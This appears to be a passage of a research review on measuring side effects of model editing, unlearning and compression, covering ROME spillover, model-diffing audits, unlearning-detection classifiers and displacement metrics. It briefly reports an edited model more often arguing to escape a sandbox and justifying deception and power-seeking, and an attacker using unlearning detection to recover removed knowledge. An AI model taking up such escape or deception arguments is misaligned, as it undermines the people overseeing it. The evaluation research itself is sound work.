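One edit set the theater director Abel Seyler's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania. Another placed a man named Mohammad Naseem in Tajikistan. After the edits, the model often responded to unrelated prompts with passages about politics and human rights in Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. Where the original model listed an actor's films, the edited model often described an exile, a political prisoner or an assassination victim. GPT-5's description of this change had an AUC of 0.877 on its own group of prompts but only 0.555 on the others.

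Pope and colleagues suggest that the edited facts influenced what the model wrote about other subjects. That is plausible, but none of the ten edits mentioned Belarus, and the researchers didn't try a different set of facts. The case would be much stronger if ten edits about Brazil produced passages about Brazilian politics. All three audit runs also seem to have used the same edited model, so they show that the audit is repeatable but don't establish that ROME usually has this effect.

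The edited model also tended to turn prompts into questionnaires, with rating scales, answer keys and diagnostic labels. Pope and colleagues suspect that it learned this from the question format of the ZsRE edits. That could also explain why ZsRE edits seemed to change the style of unrelated answers in the λ experiment.

They report a third change, a greater willingness to justify deception and favor gaining power, but the evidence is weaker. For example, according to GPT-5's description of the statements about escaping a sandbox, the edited model more often described the restriction as imprisonment and argued for escape. The full description had an AUC of 0.584, and a shortened version focused on this point had 0.562. If the judge also read 200 texts for the shortened version, an AUC of at least 0.567 would occur by chance in about 1 in 20 tests.

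Long descriptions make such claims hard to assess. Each usually combines several differences, and the judge needs only one to identify the model. If a description mentions questionnaires and a taste for power, it could pass the blind test on the questionnaires alone. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that a confirmed description may be wrong in parts. They also use GPT-5 to summarize recurring themes but don't test the themes statistically.

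A conventional test on the Persona statements, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply, had found that the edits shifted the probability of agreement by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. Across topics, the size of this shift was almost unrelated to the AUC, with a correlation below 0.08. The test can't detect changes after the first word, such as when a model agrees with a statement as often as before but then adds a personality quiz.

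### What the unlearned model wrote about

The Harry Potter model's confirmed differences were almost all on BOLD. The model more often left blanks, asked the user to supply the missing words, or gave vague or incorrect completions where the original model gave names and dates. None of the confirmed descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The highest AUC was 0.644, so the damage was mild, but it affected factual completions on subjects such as religious denominations and careers in psychology.

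The details in the descriptions need checking. One description lists it as an error that the unlearned model called Daniel DiNardo a cardinal instead of an archbishop, but he has been both. The blind test can't catch such mistakes because it measures only whether the whole description helps the judge.

The audit measures only side effects, and only on the subjects in the three prompt collections. None of the collections is about Harry Potter, so the audit also doesn't show whether the model had forgotten him.

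### Training a classifier to recognize unlearning

Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to find out whether an outsider could tell that a model had undergone unlearning. An attacker who could tell might focus on recovering the dangerous knowledge the developer had tried to remove. The classifiers learn the difference between two models from examples, without a description of it.

They applied RMU and NPO to four models, using WMDP as the forget set. For each unlearned model, they trained a classifier on replies to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. In the classifier, LLM2Vec, an encoder built from a language model, converts each reply into a vector, and a small neural network predicts whether the original or the unlearned model wrote it. They tested the classifier on replies to 355 new questions from each set and to everyday requests from UltraChat, a conversation dataset not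 used in training.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy after RMU. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The last column gives the model's MMLU score before and after unlearning.

| Model | Replies to WMDP | Replies to MMLU | Replies to UltraChat | Model's MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 90.6% | 53.7% | 50.1% | 58.5% → 57.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% | 63.4% → 59.6% |
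| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.1% | 76.9% | 65.1% | 77.6% → 76.2% |
| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 72.4% → 70.6% |

Yi-34B lost less than two points on MMLU after unlearning, yet for nearly 96 per cent of the replies to MMLU questions, the classifier correctly identified whether the original or the unlearned version had written them. A model can therefore write very differently and still choose almost as many correct answers. In one example, the two versions explained a question about clustering algorithms in different words but both chose "All of the above".

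Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. The Yi-34B results support this, but on MMLU and UltraChat, unlearning was slightly easier to detect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the larger Qwen model. The four models also come from different families, and RMU was run with different settings on each, so size is only one possible explanation.

Accuracy after NPO was nearly perfect for all four models, not just Zephyr-7B. This was easy to achieve because NPO had badly damaged the models' writing. Yi-34B, for instance, produced sample replies that were strings of special tokens, even to a harmless question about public health, and its MMLU score fell from 72.4 to 41.5 per cent.

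The classifier only had to separate an original model from an unlearned one, so these experiments don't show that it recognizes unlearning in particular. A model given harmless further training might be just as easy to distinguish from the original. A comparison with such a model would show how much of the detectable change is specific to unlearning.

### The effect of the prompts and the judge

An audit can find only differences that its prompts bring out. Testing the Harry Potter model on Persona alone would have found no side effects. The ten edits produced confirmed differences on 30 per cent of the Persona topics, 75 per cent of the BOLD topics and 85 per cent of the TruthfulQA topics, so no single rate describes how much the edits changed the model's writing.

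A trained classifier has the same limitation, because what it detects depends on its training examples. When Chen and colleagues trained the Yi-34B classifier only on replies to WMDP, its accuracy on MMLU replies dropped from 95.8 to 61.4 per cent. For Llama-3.1-8B, it dropped from 78.9 to 51.8 per cent, close to chance.

The number of confirmed differences also depends on the judge. Pope and colleagues repeated their audits with two other judges. For the ten edits, the average number of confirmed differences per prompt collection was 29.3 with Qwen, 16.7 with GPT-5-nano and 14.0 with Gemini. The reasoning training was the largest change and the unlearning was the smallest under all three judges, so the ranking is more reliable than the counts.

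The counts also depend on other choices and vary between runs. By default, GPT-5 periodically receives a reminder of the differences it has already described and an instruction to find new ones. With the Gemini judge and the Persona prompts, turning this instruction off raised the number of confirmed differences after the edits from 9 to 18. In the main experiment, the average of 41 had a standard deviation of 12 across three runs.

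Chen and colleagues found that accuracy also depends on the text encoder. On the same UltraChat replies from Yi-34B after RMU, accuracy was 87.5 per cent with LLM2Vec, 69.2 with BERT, 62.4 with GPT-2 and 59.7 with T5. Accuracies from two studies therefore can't be compared unless both use the same judge and similar prompts.

### Rare failures and conspicuous habits

AUC depends on how often a difference appears as well as how clear it is. Suppose an edited model gives dangerous advice in 3.4 per cent of its replies and the original never does. A judge that always recognized the advice, and gave all other replies the same score, would have an AUC of only 0.517. A test with 100 texts from each model would include about three dangerous replies, too few to confirm the difference. GPT-5 might not describe the difference in the first place, because a sample of 20 replies has only about a 50 per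 cent chance of containing an example.

The 3.4 per cent comes from *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, in which Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen-2.5-7B with a version trained on risky financial advice. They collected both models' replies to 1,000 requests that real users had made to chatbots, and used language models to find and test descriptions of the differences. For each prompt, a judge model compares the two replies and picks the one that fits the description better, or neither. They report the frequency, which is the share of prompts on which the description applies to either reply, and the accuracy, which is the share of those prompts on which the judge picks the expected model.

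| Description of the retrained model | Frequency | Accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 0.034 |
| Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% | 0.730 |

The combined score is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the expected model minus the share on which it picks the other one. The score for shorter replies is more than 20 times the score for harmful advice. Kempf and colleagues argue for reporting frequency and accuracy separately, so that a rare but unmistakable change doesn't look the same as a common but faint one.

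Changes in length and layout are especially easy to find. The retrained Qwen model's replies averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that one of the clearest differences was a rise in the share of replies containing a table, from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. They also used KL divergence to search for the tokens on which two models' probabilities differed most, and again found mainly formatting.

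A high AUC or classifier accuracy can therefore come from a habit that few users would mind. One way to check is to have another model paraphrase the texts before the judge reads them. Chen and colleagues report such a test on Llama-3.1-8B after RMU, in which the classifier's accuracy on MMLU barely changed, from 78.9 to 78.1 per cent. If the paraphrasing removed differences in wording, the classifier must have relied on something else. But the paper describes the test in one place as paraphrasing the replies and in another as paraphrasing the questions. Only paraphrasing the replies would rule out a quirk of wording, and even a careful paraphrase may preserve a reply's length and structure.

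An audit of a model's text can miss a change that rarely shows in that text. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is a woman. Their audit found side effects of the training (shorter replies, factual errors and occasional repetition) but not the assumption itself. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit it, and even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

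## Whether a measure should ignore what changed

A measure of displacement can leave out three things: which answer replaced which, whether the new answer is better or worse, and which topic the question was about. It can leave out one without leaving out the others, as these four measures show.

| Measure | Which answer replaced which | Better or worse | Which topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL averaged over all prompts | No | No | No |
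| KL reported for each topic | No | No | Yes |
| Change in accuracy over all prompts | No | Net change only | No |
| Rate at which edited answers leak into other prompts | Partly | No | No |

No divergence can fill the first column, because a divergence keeps the same value when the tokens' names are swapped. Researchers can break any measure down by topic, and they can add an answer key to most tests with short answers, but they disagree about whether they should.

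### The case for leaving content out, and the replies

A comparison with the original model needs no answer key, and answer keys restrict what researchers can test. For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this left 44 per cent of the questions about recently added facts and 87 per cent of those about popular subjects. Researchers can compute a KL divergence on every question. However, when the original answer was wrong, changing it can't lose a correct answer and may gain one. Counting that change as equal to losing a correct answer tends to overstate the damage on topics that the model knew poorly.

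A measure that ignores content also helps catch changes that nobody expected. After an edit changed a theater director's place of death to Tirana, one audited model began to write passages about political prisoners, which few people would think to test for. A divergence rises whenever the probabilities shift, whatever the subject, but it covers only the prompts that someone chose. A high value also doesn't explain what changed, so someone has to read the outputs or have another model describe the difference.

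A third argument for ignoring what changed is that it keeps the evaluator's values out of the result. People who disagree about whether a model improves by becoming more willing to answer medical questions can still agree on how far its outputs moved. But the measure treats the original model as the standard, so it counts correcting a wrong dose the same as making the opposite change. Preferring the original model's outputs is also a value judgment, even if it is easier to apply consistently.

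A single number makes it possible to compare methods and topics, but KL does this well only when the model and test text stay the same. Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed versions of them. The analysis covered pairs of versions that differed by at least 10 per cent in how often the most likely token had changed. When both versions came from the same model and were tested on the same text, KL was lower for the version with more changed tokens in only 0.2 per cent of pairs. Across different models and texts, this happened in 10.8 per cent of pairs, compared with 1.3 per cent for total variation.

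Total variation was also close to the share of changed tokens, with a median ratio of 1.05. Rizwan and colleagues' results for AlphaEdit fit this pattern. In both prompt sets, total variation was within a percentage point of the share of prompts whose most likely token changed. Two averages from one edited model are weak evidence, and they cover only the top 20 tokens. Still, total variation seems better than KL for comparing how many answers changed on different topics.

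The match holds only on average. Almeida Felicio proves that replacing the most likely token requires a total variation of at least half that token's lead over the runner-up. In the earlier example about the capital of France, "Paris" led by 0.85, so replacing it would have required at least 0.425. Edits A and B each moved the output by only 0.40, so neither could have replaced it.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

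Engineers who compress a model want the smaller one to behave like the original. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argued in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that engineers should therefore measure the compressed model's distance from the original as well as its accuracy. They tested six ways of quantizing a model on seven sets of questions. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of the answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, changes they called flips.

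Losses and gains can nearly cancel because models are less confident when they are wrong. On MMLU, the gap between Llama-2-70B-Chat's top two options averaged 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, 30 right answers become wrong and 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 change to the correct option, 18 become right. Accuracy then falls by only 1.2 points, although 48 answers switched between right and wrong. Accuracy would stay the same if 57 per cent of the changed wrong answers became right. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is usually more than a third, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

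Flips leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Dutta and colleagues argue that users may care less about these changes, and that counting them would inflate the total in open-ended tasks, where two models' outputs rarely match exactly. Including them would have raised the number of flips on MMLU by 43 per cent. In editing, however, such a change can be the spillover that a test is meant to detect. For example, the change in the model's answer about Robert Millikan's field after the Pierre Curie edit would not count as a flip, because both answers were wrong.

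It is less clear how much flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the models' answers to 80 two-part requests. The original Llama-2-70B-Chat scored 7.43 out of 10, and its six compressed versions scored between 6.80 and 7.23. But some compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored higher than their original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. They describe flips as "only a warning" that behavior differs, since the difference may not make the model worse at a given task.

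### The size of a change and its direction

Nikolić and colleagues separated flips into improvements and losses. On a test of $N$ questions, let $\ell$ be the number that only the changed model gets right, and let $d$ be the number that only the original gets right. The volume is the total number of flips, $\mathrm{vol}=\ell+d$, and the direction is the share of flips that are improvements, $f=\ell/\mathrm{vol}$.

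The changed model has $\ell-d$ more correct answers than the original. Since $\ell=f\cdot\mathrm{vol}$ and $d=(1-f)\cdot\mathrm{vol}$, this difference equals $\mathrm{vol}\,(2f-1)$. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{score}=\text{reference score}+\frac{\mathrm{vol}\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

Suppose a test has 100 questions, the original model scores 70 per cent and 20 answers flip.

| $f$ | Improvements | Losses | New score |
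|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 15 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 15 | 5 | 80% |

The volume is the same in every row, so a measure that tracks only volume can't tell a ten-point loss from a ten-point gain.

To find out what KL tracks, Nikolić and colleagues tested their 28 Qwen versions and 41 Devstral versions on programming, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations, with the number of versions in parentheses.

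| Correlation of KL with | Versions included | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | All | −0.72 (28) | −0.86 (41) |
| Benchmark score | Close to the original | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Volume | Close to the original | +0.94 (17) | +0.55 (16) |
| Direction, $f$ | Close to the original | −0.14 (17) | −0.41 (16) |

Across all versions, a higher KL correlated with a lower score, but this was mainly because heavily compressed versions had both. Among the versions close to the original, KL still correlated with volume, but its correlations with score and direction were not statistically significant.

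That doesn't show that KL is useless for choosing between good models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the Qwen correlation of 0.00 runs from −0.53 to +0.54. Nikolić and colleagues also set the cutoff for "close to the original" at a KL below which the correlation with score was not significant, so the definition partly guarantees the result. As a check, they instead selected the versions that kept at least 99 per cent of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting versions with nearly equal scores also weakens any correlation with score.

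The researchers also have a commercial interest in the question, because they work at ByteShape, which made 10 of the 28 Qwen versions. One of ByteShape's versions had the highest score, 0.731, with a KL of 0.050. The version with the lowest KL, 0.008, scored 0.724.

A test on individual programming problems needs no cutoff. Nikolić and colleagues compared one Qwen version with each of five others, using only problems that exactly one of the two solved. The version with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it only 42 to 49 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

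Almeida Felicio gives a stronger example from grade-school math problems. Two methods removed weights from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and both produced a KL of 0.10 nats and nearly the same rate of changed tokens. One version lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, while the other gained 4.8. A single pair doesn't show how common such gaps are, but it does show that benchmark performance can't be inferred directly from either measure.

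Measuring the direction of a change also has a weakness, because the result depends on how answers are scored. Across all 28 Qwen versions, higher KL went with higher MMLU scores (correlation +0.39). Nikolić and colleagues left MMLU out of the combined Qwen score because even the uncompressed model often started reasoning when the prompt asked for only a letter, and the scoring program marked answers wrong when it couldn't find the letter. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore be a change in answer format, and the same may be true of AdaEdit's rising accuracy on unrelated questions.

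### What carries over from compression to editing

All these experiments compressed or disturbed models, and none edited a fact. The equation for volume and direction still applies to edits, because it uses only counts of right and wrong answers and holds for any two models on the same questions. The correlations may not hold for edits. Compression adds small errors throughout a model, and Almeida Felicio found that near-ties between the top two tokens moved toward the runner-up about as often as away from it. An edit pushes the model toward a chosen answer, so its side effects may lean in one direction. Almeida Felicio did not test further training and warns against assuming that the results extend to it.

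The KL cutoffs for "close to the original" don't carry over to editing studies either, because they come from an average over Wikipedia text, while editing studies often measure KL only on the first token of an answer.

Comparing the direction of change across topics also needs care, because the original model's accuracy limits how many answers can flip each way. If the original gets 95 of 100 questions right, at most 5 of 20 flips can be improvements, so $f$ can't exceed 0.25. If it gets only 10 right, at most 10 of 20 flips can be losses, so $f$ can't fall below 0.5. An edit can therefore look harmful on a familiar topic and beneficial on an unfamiliar one merely because the original model's accuracy differed. It is fairer to report the share of originally right answers that became wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that became right.

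Some flips have nothing to do with the change under study. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small decision models, Blagojevich and Sunderland count only the flips beyond those that come from restarting a model, running it on a different software engine or changing its batches. The same precaution makes sense for edits, especially small ones. If a restart alone flips 3 answers in 100, an edit that flips 4 has probably done very little.

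### Changes that ought to happen

On unrelated prompts, editing aims to keep the outputs the same, as compression does. But answers about facts that follow from the edit should change, so an unchanged answer is a failure there even though its displacement is zero.

RippleEdits shows how often such failures occur. Cohen and colleagues tested only edits that had worked, so the model already gave the new fact when asked directly. Across the models and three sets of edits, the editing methods averaged only 38 to 66 per cent on the six criteria. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the model got 53.8 per cent of logical consequences right for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5 per cent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more related facts to update.

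They also sorted 200 failures for each of three models after ROME edits.

| Model | Gave the original answer | Declined to answer | Gave another wrong answer or unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| GPT-NeoX | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| LLaMA | 20.5% | 45% | 34.5% |

A test that rewards unchanged answers would pass the failures in the first column. In the other two columns, the answer changed, as it should have, but not to the right one, so displacement alone can't distinguish those failures from a correct update.

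*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores wanted and unwanted changes separately. Its positive ripple rate covers facts that should change, and is the share for which the edited model gives the new answer. Its negative ripple rate covers facts that should stay the same, and is the share that the model got right before the edit and wrong afterwards. The paper reports both rates for GPT-J.

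| Method | Wanted changes made | Facts damaged |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| MEMIT | 58.2% | 65.9% |
| PMET | 58.9% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| GLAME | 68.2% | 54.5% |

AlphaEdit and GLAME, which uses a network of related facts to plan its edits, made nearly the same share of the wanted changes. But the share of facts damaged that should have stayed the same was 17 percentage points higher for AlphaEdit. An unedited model would score zero on both measures, so it would get a perfect score on a test that reported only damage.

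The negative ripple rate is hard to compare across topics because it divides by all the facts that should stay the same, including those the original model got wrong, which an edit can't damage under this definition. On a topic where the model knew 40 per cent of these facts, the rate can't exceed 40 per cent, even if the edited model gets every fact wrong. Dividing only by the facts the model knew before the edit would remove this limit.

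Other papers focus only on unwanted side effects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024), for example, uses "ripple effect" mainly to mean these, so a smaller ripple effect is better in that paper.

### Leaving out the facts that should change

One compromise is to compute displacement only on facts that an edit shouldn't affect, so that the target is again zero. Nobody then has to judge which answer replaced which, but someone still has to choose those facts.

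The 2026 paper builds such lists by using logical rules to find facts that should change and a language model to help find those that shouldn't. In an audit of 200 edits from each of three test sets, 92.8 per cent of the facts listed as ones that should change, and 95.4 per cent of those listed as ones that shouldn't, were listed correctly. If about 5 per cent of the supposedly unaffected facts should really change, a perfect edit would change those answers too, so a difference of a few points between two methods could come from errors in the list. The audit did not check for facts missing from the lists. Cohen and colleagues say it is unclear how to decide automatically which facts an edit should affect.

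Disputed facts, such as where Humphrey lives after he changes employers, fit neither list. Reporting them as a separate group shows readers the dispute without letting it affect the main result.

If a measure leaves out the facts that should change, those facts need a separate test. One option is to measure the edited model's displacement from the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues tried this kind of prompt, with an instruction to imagine that the fact was true. For edits about popular subjects, the prompted LLaMA got 57.2 per cent of the logical consequences right, compared with 22.0 per cent after ROME edits. The prompted model could therefore serve as a rough guide to how the edited one should answer, but it is wrong too often to replace an answer key.

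### Weighting topics by importance

Another compromise keeps the answers' content out of the measure but takes account of the topic. With $D_t$ for the displacement on topic $t$ and $w_t$ for the weight of that topic, the overall score is

$$D=\sum_t w_t D_t,\qquad \sum_t w_t=1.$$

Suppose one edit changes 2 per cent of answers about medicine and 20 per cent of answers about films, while a second changes 6 per cent and 4 per cent. With equal weights, the average change is 11 per cent for the first edit and 5 per cent for the second, so the second looks safer. If medicine gets 90 per cent of the weight, the averages are 3.8 and 5.8 per cent, and the first looks safer. The ranking reverses when the weight on medicine passes 80 per cent.

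A fair objection to weighting topics is that whoever chooses the weights can decide the ranking. But an unweighted average also weights each topic by its number of prompts, and often nobody chose those numbers to reflect importance. Publishing each topic's result and the weight at which the ranking reverses lets readers apply their own priorities.

Weights also can't correct for the model's starting confidence, which affects both KL and the share of changed answers. And the score still counts a corrected dose the same as a new error, no matter how much weight medicine gets.

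The editing method in the 2026 paper uses a different kind of weight, which reflects the risk of spillover rather than how much the affected topic matters to users. While planning an edit, the method penalizes a change more heavily if the fact's key closely resembles the key of a fact that should stay the same. The weight runs from 1 to 2 and is used to produce the edit, not to measure the result.

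### Reporting size and direction side by side

A two-part report gives the displacement on every prompt and, where an answer key exists, the number of answers that went from wrong to right and the number that went from right to wrong. The displacement covers questions nobody can mark, which is the main advantage of a content-agnostic measure. The counts show whether the model lost any correct answers when the displacement was large. Changes from one wrong answer to another should be counted separately, since they affect neither accuracy nor the other two counts.

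Small tests can make the direction of a change look more certain than it is. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 losses among 20 flipped answers would occur about 4 per cent of the time, but one at least as uneven as 6 losses among 8 would occur 29 per cent of the time. Topic-by-topic tests often have only a handful of flips per topic, so they may show that answers changed but not whether the model got better or worse.

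The answer key also has to match the purpose of the change. An ordinary benchmark describes the world before the edit, so facts that follow from the edit need a new key. Once an edit has moved Humphrey to MIT, the model should answer "Cambridge, Massachusetts" when asked where he works, but the ordinary benchmark would count that answer as a loss.

If the goal of unlearning is suppression, it succeeds when the model stops correctly answering a question about the forget set. If the goal is to match a retrained model, this change is a success only when the retrained model would also get the question wrong.
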